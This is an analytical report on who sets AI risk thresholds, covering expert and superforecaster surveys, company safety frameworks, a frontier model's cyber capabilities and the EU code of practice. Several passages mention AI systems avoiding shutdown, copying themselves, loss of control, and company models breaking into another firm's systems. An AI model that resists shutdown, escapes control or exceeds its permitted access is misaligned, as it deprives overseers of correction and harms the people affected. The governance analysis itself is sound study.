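Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, but safety researchers were far more worried. Two panels with the same balance of academic and industry members could therefore view the risk very differently if one had more specialists in AI safety.

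The size of this gap is uncertain. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Most came from the fellowship program that funded the study. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded. People also choose their specialty, and someone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated is unlikely to become a safety researcher.

Many of the other experts knew little about the field's main ideas. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing such arguments than from rejecting them.

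The evidence for this is weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. To test whether arguments change minds, Field randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three passages on the dangers of technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their views hardly changed, and Field could not establish that any passage had an effect. A few minutes of reading is not equivalent to years of familiarity, but the result gives little reason to expect that briefing a panel of skeptics would bring their views into line with those of safety researchers.

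### Subject experts and skilled forecasters

Another way to choose a panel is by how well its members have predicted other events. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, typically on geopolitics, and most are not AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, has repeatedly compared them with subject experts.

The first large comparison was a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The two groups worked together for months and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

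The tournament's subject experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. About 42 percent of the subject experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. AI experts recruited in another way might have given lower estimates.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller follow-up project that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart typical experts are. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the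 project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

At the start of the debate, the median worried participant estimated a 25 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100, while the median skeptic estimated 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures had changed only slightly, to 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so for a reason that had little to do with the debate: policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk.

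Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants reasoned from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

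The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was METR or a similar group concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Better evaluations of AI models may therefore leave most of such a gap unresolved.

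### A smaller gap in newer surveys

Newer surveys find much smaller differences between the two kinds of expert. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a series of monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between experts and superforecasters, and no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But the median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did.

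Individual experts still vary widely. One LEAP survey asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2030. The median expert said 20 percent, but a quarter of the experts said at least 50 percent and another quarter said 10 percent or less. Forecasts were similar across categories of expert, so on this question the choice of individuals could have affected a panel's forecast much more than the choice of professions.

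In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector respondents were less supportive of compute thresholds than other respondents. If people in industry forecast AI much as others do, different forecasts may not explain this gap. The groups might instead disagree about how useful the thresholds are or how much burden they justify. However, the two surveys asked different people different questions.

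In a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports that experts put the chance of AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Two panel members who agree on how dangerous any given AI system is could therefore differ fivefold in their overall estimates if they expect different rates of progress.

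On some questions, superforecasters have also come to expect faster AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026, they expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate, by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts had. Someone who appointed superforecasters in 2022 to get a cautious view of AI progress might now get forecasts of faster progress than experts would give.

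### Forecasts of biological risk

Biological weapons are among the main dangers that AI capability thresholds address, and the experts include people who do the relevant laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, but it rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain capabilities. The experts' estimates fell back close to 0.3 percent if AI models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

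In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues could compare forecasts with a real result. They asked 77 people to predict the outcome of a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025.

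| | Would complete all three core tasks with the internet only | Would complete all three with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. The median superforecaster's figures imply that language models would double the success rate, while the median virologist's imply an increase of only a third. There were only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, so the differences between the groups could also be due to chance.

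A panel that overestimates what novices can do without AI will think many people are already dangerous, while one that overestimates how much AI helps them will set the capability threshold too low. Superforecasters were more accurate about the novices, but the study provides no evidence that they were better at judging AI's contribution.

Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would change if novices using newer models did better in the same trial. The median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. A panel could use estimates like these to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. If it would accept a risk of up to 0.7 percent, it would set the capability threshold at a model that enables 25 percent of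 novices to succeed. A panel with different estimates would set a different capability threshold even if it accepted the same risk.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

On many measures, AI has improved faster than either experts or superforecasters expected. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In the first biological risk study, most experts thought language models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test before 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in July 2025, a model had already matched one.

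Within weeks, new evidence cast doubt on other forecasts. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed. In the following LEAP survey, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The only reason this did not count as a restriction on initial release was that Anthropic had already released the models.

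In the laboratory trial, by contrast, most forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did. Experts have therefore underestimated AI's test scores but, in this one case, overestimated its practical usefulness in mid-2025. The trial is more than a year old, and newer models may help more. A panel that combined experts and superforecasters would still have made the mistakes the two groups shared.

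### Disagreement about how much risk to accept

These forecasting studies mostly measure how likely people think harm is, not how much risk they would accept. Some skeptics in the 2023 project still wanted strong action. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying the same way they would to a 25 percent chance.

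Under the formula for when to act, *p* ≥ *C*/(*C* + *L*), people with such different estimates could still agree on safeguards, depending on how much worse they consider a catastrophe than adding unnecessary safeguards. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad, a panel member should act at a probability of about 0.1 percent. At the project's end, the median skeptic's estimate was 0.12 percent and the median worried participant's was about 170 times as high, at 20 percent, so both would act. If the catastrophe would be only 99 times as bad, the threshold would rise to 1 percent, and only the worried participant would act.

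Experts and superforecasters now give similar odds of a serious accident, but they might still disagree about how much delay or expense is worth accepting to prevent one. Field came closer to measuring this by asking experts when people should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Those who took AI risk more seriously tended to favor waiting longer. This fits the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, in which disagreements about AI came more often from beliefs about facts than from values. But Field's result does not show how much risk anyone would accept, because each expert answered based on their own estimate of the danger.

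AI experts do not agree on how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Schuett and colleagues found only moderate support for basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, limits from other industries or cost-benefit analysis (each averaged about 0.6). Respondents were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). They were also neutral on whether exceeding a threshold should automatically rule out releasing a model (0.00), mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

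Months of discussion alone did little to narrow disagreement about probabilities in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 project. Estimates of outbreak risk did move closer together in the study by Parry and colleagues, but only after participants had learned both the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The study cannot separate these two influences, but since discussion did so little in the other projects, the trial's results may have had the larger effect.

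None of these studies measured how much risk people would accept before and after a discussion. But consultation has changed which risks some experts think thresholds should cover. A November 2024 draft by Raman and colleagues limited "intolerable" risks to malicious uses of AI's capabilities. They then held a workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. The final version added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, partly because of the workshop and partly because European rules were moving in the same direction.

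## Who sets thresholds inside AI companies

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone, but companies still set most of the thresholds for their own models. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but leave most of the thresholds up to them. The frameworks make clear which offices have the authority to decide, but include much less about who the outside advisers are and whether anyone disagreed.

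### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's thresholds for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

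The chief executive and the officer also judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. In-house experts draft it, colleagues look for weaknesses, and these two make the final decision. They then inform the board and the trust. They need those bodies' approval only if their case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

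OpenAI published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. For each kind of danger, staff write a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, and set thresholds to match. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews and approves the threat models. It also recommends safeguards, which the company's top leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

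| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes changes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | For the governance framework, the Safety Advisory Group or senior staff such as the head of preparedness and the general counsel |
| Who approves or oversees changes | The board, after consulting the trust | The legal department runs the process, and two boards or their committees oversee important changes |
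| Who has the final say on a model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Top leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Role of outside experts | Anthropic usually asks for comments, and sometimes must get a formal review | OpenAI may ask for advice |
| What the company publishes | Risk Reports with some redactions, and a log of policy changes | Test results for its models, and a log of changes with reasons |

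Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to naming the experts it consults informally, explaining how it chose them or publishing their objections. Readers therefore cannot compare these experts' views with those of people the company did not consult. For the US drug committees, by contrast, researchers can look up each member's vote and financial ties.

Anthropic's formal external reviews are more open. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and the trust has to approve them. They see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publish their disagreements with it. But Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if both a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. *Anthropic's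 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, observes that the reports still depend largely on what the company discloses about itself.

Anthropic also gives its staff some ways to object. At least 200 employees can read each Risk Report in full, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board and the trust receive the internal criticism along with the report, but the public does not.

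### Other developers

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* traces the four versions of the framework that Google DeepMind has published since May 2024. Under the second version, from February 2025, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approved the response when a model neared a threshold. In the third, Google DeepMind (2025) explained in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The fourth, from April 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels" for some kinds of risk, in addition to the existing critical capability levels.

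Executives also make the final decision at other companies. Under the framework Microsoft published in February 2025, the executives responsible for its AI governance program, or their delegates, decide whether to approve a high-risk model's deployment. Under Amazon's framework from the same month, evaluators report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards.

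METR, an evaluation nonprofit, compared twelve company policies and found accountability mechanisms in all of them. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

These policies were not developed independently. OpenAI based its criteria for choosing which dangers to track partly on Meta's framework, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI also credits METR with first proposing this kind of policy. Companies that copy one another can repeat one another's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a threshold is in the right place.

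### Three companies' lines on cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds. Its comparison on cyberattacks uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 version instead.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks, in brief | Compared with what attackers could do otherwise? |
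|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Yes, with what they could do without generative AI |
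| Anthropic | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not applicable |

OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but a model could cross one and not the other. For example, a model might be able to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies, but the criminals who use it would mostly have succeeded with their existing tools. That model would cross OpenAI's threshold because of what it can do, but it might not cross Google DeepMind's because it would add little harm.

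Anthropic's policy once listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but acknowledged that the right threshold was unclear. Anthropic removed the category in the February 2026 rewrite and has not restored it in any of the four later versions. Anterola and colleagues say that Anthropic still tests its models' cyber capabilities but does not commit in the policy to adding safeguards at a certain point. Anthropic covers legally defined risks in separate compliance documents, so a cyber threshold may exist outside this policy.

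The people who made these choices were broadly similar, executives advised by in-house researchers, so profession and type of employer can't easily explain why the companies' thresholds differ. The differences resemble disagreements between similar medical panels, except that the companies also had different models and commercial positions. A gap between insiders' and outsiders' thresholds would have to be larger than these differences to show that being an insider matters.

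Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, but OpenAI's two documents also suggest that companies do not always do this. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Although the financial figures differ at least a hundredfold, the governance framework's upper two cyber tiers have almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the harm it wanted to prevent, the smaller harm would probably have led to lower thresholds.

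### Measuring the lines in dollars

To compare such different definitions, Anterola and colleagues convert capabilities into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of one kind each year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, expected harm rises to $200 million, so the model adds $150 million.

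The method then adjusts for who can use the model. If access controls cut exposure to a tenth of its level under public access, the same model would add $15 million. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reasonably require different safeguards if one sells access to anyone and the other only to selected customers.

Anterola and colleagues start from other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. By their central figures, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level. This implies that public access to a model with the capabilities they assume would add about $67 billion in harm a year. The cybercrime estimate has a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even if every other number were right, the permitted exposure could range from about 7.5 percent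 down to 0.75 percent.

The other numbers are less certain. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and effects of access controls themselves, and they present the values as illustrations. Small differences in judgment can produce large differences in the result because the method multiplies the chances of completing each stage of an attack. If one expert gives each of five stages a 60 percent chance and another gives each 80 percent, their estimates for the whole attack are 8 percent and 33 percent. Anterola and colleagues recommend replacing their figures with estimates based on a structured survey of experts and other evidence, so someone would again have to decide which experts to ask.

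They also propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In the tests they cite, no model did so until April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten.

Even this rule leaves room for judgment, because whoever decides how many attempts to make sets part of the threshold. To avoid relying on a lucky result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they use, a single success is always enough. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time would cross the threshold in about 40 percent of tests with ten attempts, but 92 percent of tests with fifty.

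### Shared definitions

Developers work on common definitions through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI and other leading developers founded in 2023. Its members have an interest in the result, but they also have experience applying thresholds, which few outsiders have.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how companies build threat models for cyberattacks. They first state their assumptions about attackers, from novices to well-organized groups, and about the skills, tools and resources an attack requires. They also decide which weaknesses and motives to consider, then identify the worst plausible outcomes, partly by studying past attacks such as NotPetya, destructive software that spread worldwide in 2017.

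Agreeing on these steps makes frameworks easier to compare, but two companies can follow all of them and still set different thresholds. A team that worries mainly about novices may choose a lower capability threshold than one that worries about government hackers, because a novice needs less help to become more dangerous. The choice of past attacks also matters. A team that starts from NotPetya will look for models that could help cause billions of dollars in damage, and may pay less attention to many small frauds with the same total cost.

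The Forum can also influence what a company considers a danger. OpenAI says it may use feedback from the Forum, academics, independent specialists and the US government when deciding which capabilities to track.

OpenAI has also planned a more specialized advisory group, a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Such defenders know a great deal about how well defenses work. They may also consider a missed attack worse than a delayed product, which would tend to make their advice stricter than that of product managers.

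### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators much closer access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

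OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

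The evaluators can challenge a company's account of its models, but the company keeps the power to set thresholds and release models. Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners represent an authority that can order a bank to change its practices.

The companies also chose these evaluators, and all four organizations specialize in testing or understanding AI systems. METR helped invent the kind of policy it now helps to check. In Field's survey, safety researchers were far more worried about catastrophic risks than other AI experts, so these evaluators may well be stricter than a random group of AI researchers. They are also less likely to contribute the views of skeptics, or of people who would suffer from a cyberattack or a delayed medical discovery.

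### How OpenAI applied its highest cyber threshold

The best-documented recent decision concerns OpenAI's model Astra. On August 7, 2026, the company said Astra might have reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that it had. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. In a test on 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's browser, it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

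The threshold requires a model to do this in "many" critical systems. OpenAI read that requirement broadly. Its published examples cover only a few systems, so it could have tried to avoid the label by arguing that Astra had not met the definition.

But OpenAI also decided how much protection was enough. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, which it had not yet done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large run on August 28. Four days later, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that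 its safeguards were good enough for release.

In both announcements, OpenAI left out the names of the experts who assessed Astra and whether any of them disagreed. Outsiders can judge the examples OpenAI chose to publish, but they cannot tell whether a different group of experts would have called Astra Critical earlier or demanded stronger safeguards before release.

It is uncertain who does this work at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the *Financial Times* described the team as having been disbanded in July, while OpenAI insists that it still exists. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have released a new version by early December 2026.

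### Whether developers resemble surgeons

Surgeons tend to rate their own operations more favorably than other doctors do. If AI developers are like them, they will judge their own models too favorably and set thresholds too high. Companies also have an incentive to set thresholds too high, because they bear most of the cost of delaying a model, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

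A company could estimate the risk of a catastrophe perfectly and still set a threshold far too lenient for everyone else if it counted only part of the harm. Under the formula for when to act, if a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, a company that counted all the harm would act at a probability of 1 percent. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm would wait until the probability reached about 9 percent.

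However, a company that cares only about the public could arrive at the same figure. If a pause prevented only a tenth of the harm because competitors kept building dangerous models, its benefit would also shrink to a tenth, and the company would again wait until the risk was about 9 percent. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it stopped promising to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what other companies did. Readers therefore cannot tell from a lenient policy whether the company was selfish or pessimistic about its competitors.

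Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also became harder to cross in one respect as its models improved. In early February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the policy later that month, and in July it clarified that a model would not cross the new threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress steady.

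Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in that case. This is a reasonable definition, but outsiders who worry more about missing the danger might have preferred the broader one. Some revisions have been stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for weapons development in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the trust power to demand external reviews.

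OpenAI's use of its High cyber threshold is some evidence against the comparison with surgeons. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex, released that month, failed all ten attempts at the simulated network attack. OpenAI therefore seems to have required stronger safeguards at least two months before one of its models would have crossed the line that Anterola and colleagues proposed. But they meant that line as a minimum, so a company could be stricter than it and still more lenient than most outside experts would like.

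Developers may also know more about their models than outsiders do. They can test a model for weeks before anyone else sees it, and they know which training methods might bring out hidden abilities. This is a strong reason to involve them in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a weaker reason to let them choose the threshold, because they can know what a model can do without knowing how many criminals would use it or how much risk the public should accept. The virologists who predicted the results of the laboratory trial knew the work well, yet they greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI.

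The employees who assess danger may be stricter than outsiders, because many safety researchers choose the work out of worry about AI. A company can therefore contain both the people most likely to want a low threshold and the people most likely to want a high one. At Anthropic and OpenAI, safety researchers can draft and recommend thresholds, but executives and directors have the final say. Replacing a cautious researcher might therefore change the advice but not the threshold, which a new chief executive could change even if the advice stayed the same.

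Strict thresholds could sometimes be good for business too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, and staff must respond to the most serious alerts within 30 minutes. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one. If a regulator applied the same threshold to every developer, the largest might gain more from weaker competition than they lost in extra costs. Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry than it promises to adopt alone, which is consistent with a commercial motive. It is equally consistent with Anthropic's own explanation, that safeguards work better when all developers have them, and Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

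The surgeon comparison gives a reason to suspect that company thresholds are too lenient, but little idea of how lenient. Medical researchers could measure the effect because surgeons and other doctors rated the same patients on the same scale. AI companies publish the final threshold and usually a single verdict on each model, but not the private judgments behind them. Anthropic's external reviewers have to publish their disagreements with its Risk Reports, so their reviews could provide some of the first direct comparisons between insiders' and outsiders' judgments of the same models.

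## Who draws lines outside the companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris. Raman and colleagues took this as a sign that governments were willing to challenge the limits companies set for themselves. But the Paris summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds. Legislators, government-appointed experts and scientists who organized themselves drew the lines that now exist outside the companies. Most of these lines determine which models or harms deserve attention, and few limit how much risk is acceptable.

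### The experts behind the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. A voluntary code of practice describes how. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the final text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 other participants.

The Commission's AI Office chose the 13 experts from applicants. Its criteria were expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of the biographies the Commission published mentions a current job at an AI developer. Nine worked at universities, three at nonprofits and one independently. Ten were EU citizens, but seven of the 13 worked at universities outside the EU, including three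 at Stanford.

Nine of the 13 experts led the three working groups on risk. They were mostly computer scientists and specialists in AI policy, and two had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. The only two law professors among the 13 worked on copyright.

The European Commission reports that participants could comment on each draft and that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first. Companies that build general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Code was mainly addressed to these companies, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

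Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the workshops gave the industry an unfair advantage. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the invited organizations. About 350 other organizations, including rights groups and smaller businesses, could not attend, and civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google complained that the developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Both complaints may be accurate, because a company can be outnumbered in a large meeting and still have better access to the people writing the text. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and relied partly on anonymous sources, but the Commission confirms that the separate workshops took place. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) complains that a few leading US companies also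 got privileged access near the end of the process.

The chairs had to be independent, but the AI Office also hired two consulting firms and a think tank to help run the process, and all three had ties to companies that develop general-purpose models. One of the firms, Wavestone, received a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments, so they may have influenced what the chairs noticed. A professor of public management told the group that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman.

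### What the Code requires and who changed it

The 13 experts left companies to decide how dangerous a model can be before they must stop. The final text, which vice-chair Alexander Zacherl reproduces in *Code of Practice* (2025), requires companies to define their own "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on a model's capabilities, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin, explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable and show the AI Office their full framework.

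CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies still decide how much risk to accept. It sees a benefit in making them decide in advance, because then they cannot relax their standards just before a release. A company is still allowed to revise its framework, but it must record how and why.

The experts had more influence over which risks companies must consider. The final Code names four that every company following it has to assess:

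- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the list in the second draft, from December 2024, also included large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the chairs to make that risk optional, and the chairs did so in the third draft, from March 2025.

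Eight of the AI Act's negotiators then objected, seven of them current or former members of the European Parliament and one who had represented the EU's national governments. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) argued that the chairs had confused the question of which models fall under the strictest rules with the question of which risks companies must assess. A model's capabilities can determine whether the strictest rules apply, they wrote, but once they do, the Act requires the company to assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

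The chairs partly reversed the change. Under the final text, companies must look for systemic risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must assess in every case. A company can conclude that the risk of discrimination is not systemic, for instance because it is not specific to the most capable models.

The choice of chairs doesn't easily explain these changes, because mostly the same people wrote all the drafts. The companies asked for the first change and got it, which is consistent with successful lobbying. But the chairs may also have made the change because the Act's wording limits systemic risks to those specific to highly capable models. Raman and colleagues had cited the second draft when they added discrimination to their own list of intolerable risks. They published the new list in February 2025, a month before the chairs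 made that risk optional.

### The EU's scientific panel

On June 1, 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel that helps it enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also announced a separate forum where industry, universities and civil society can give advice.

In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas, including cyberattacks, loss of control, methods of risk assessment, and ways to measure training compute. All eight concern finding, measuring or reducing risk. Someone who studies AI's economic effects could qualify under model evaluation, but the Commission did not ask for specialists in the downsides of delaying useful models. A panel chosen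 this way should be good at recognizing dangers but may be less prepared to judge how serious the downsides of a restriction would be.

At least four-fifths of the members should be citizens of the EU or of Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. According to the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members meet this requirement, one more than the minimum. No country has more than three members, and most members work at universities.

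Members from different countries may still have similar backgrounds, as climate assessment authors do. According to the University of Cambridge, five panel members, including the chair, belong or used to belong to the same research center. They are citizens of five different countries, so they count as diverse under the nationality rule.

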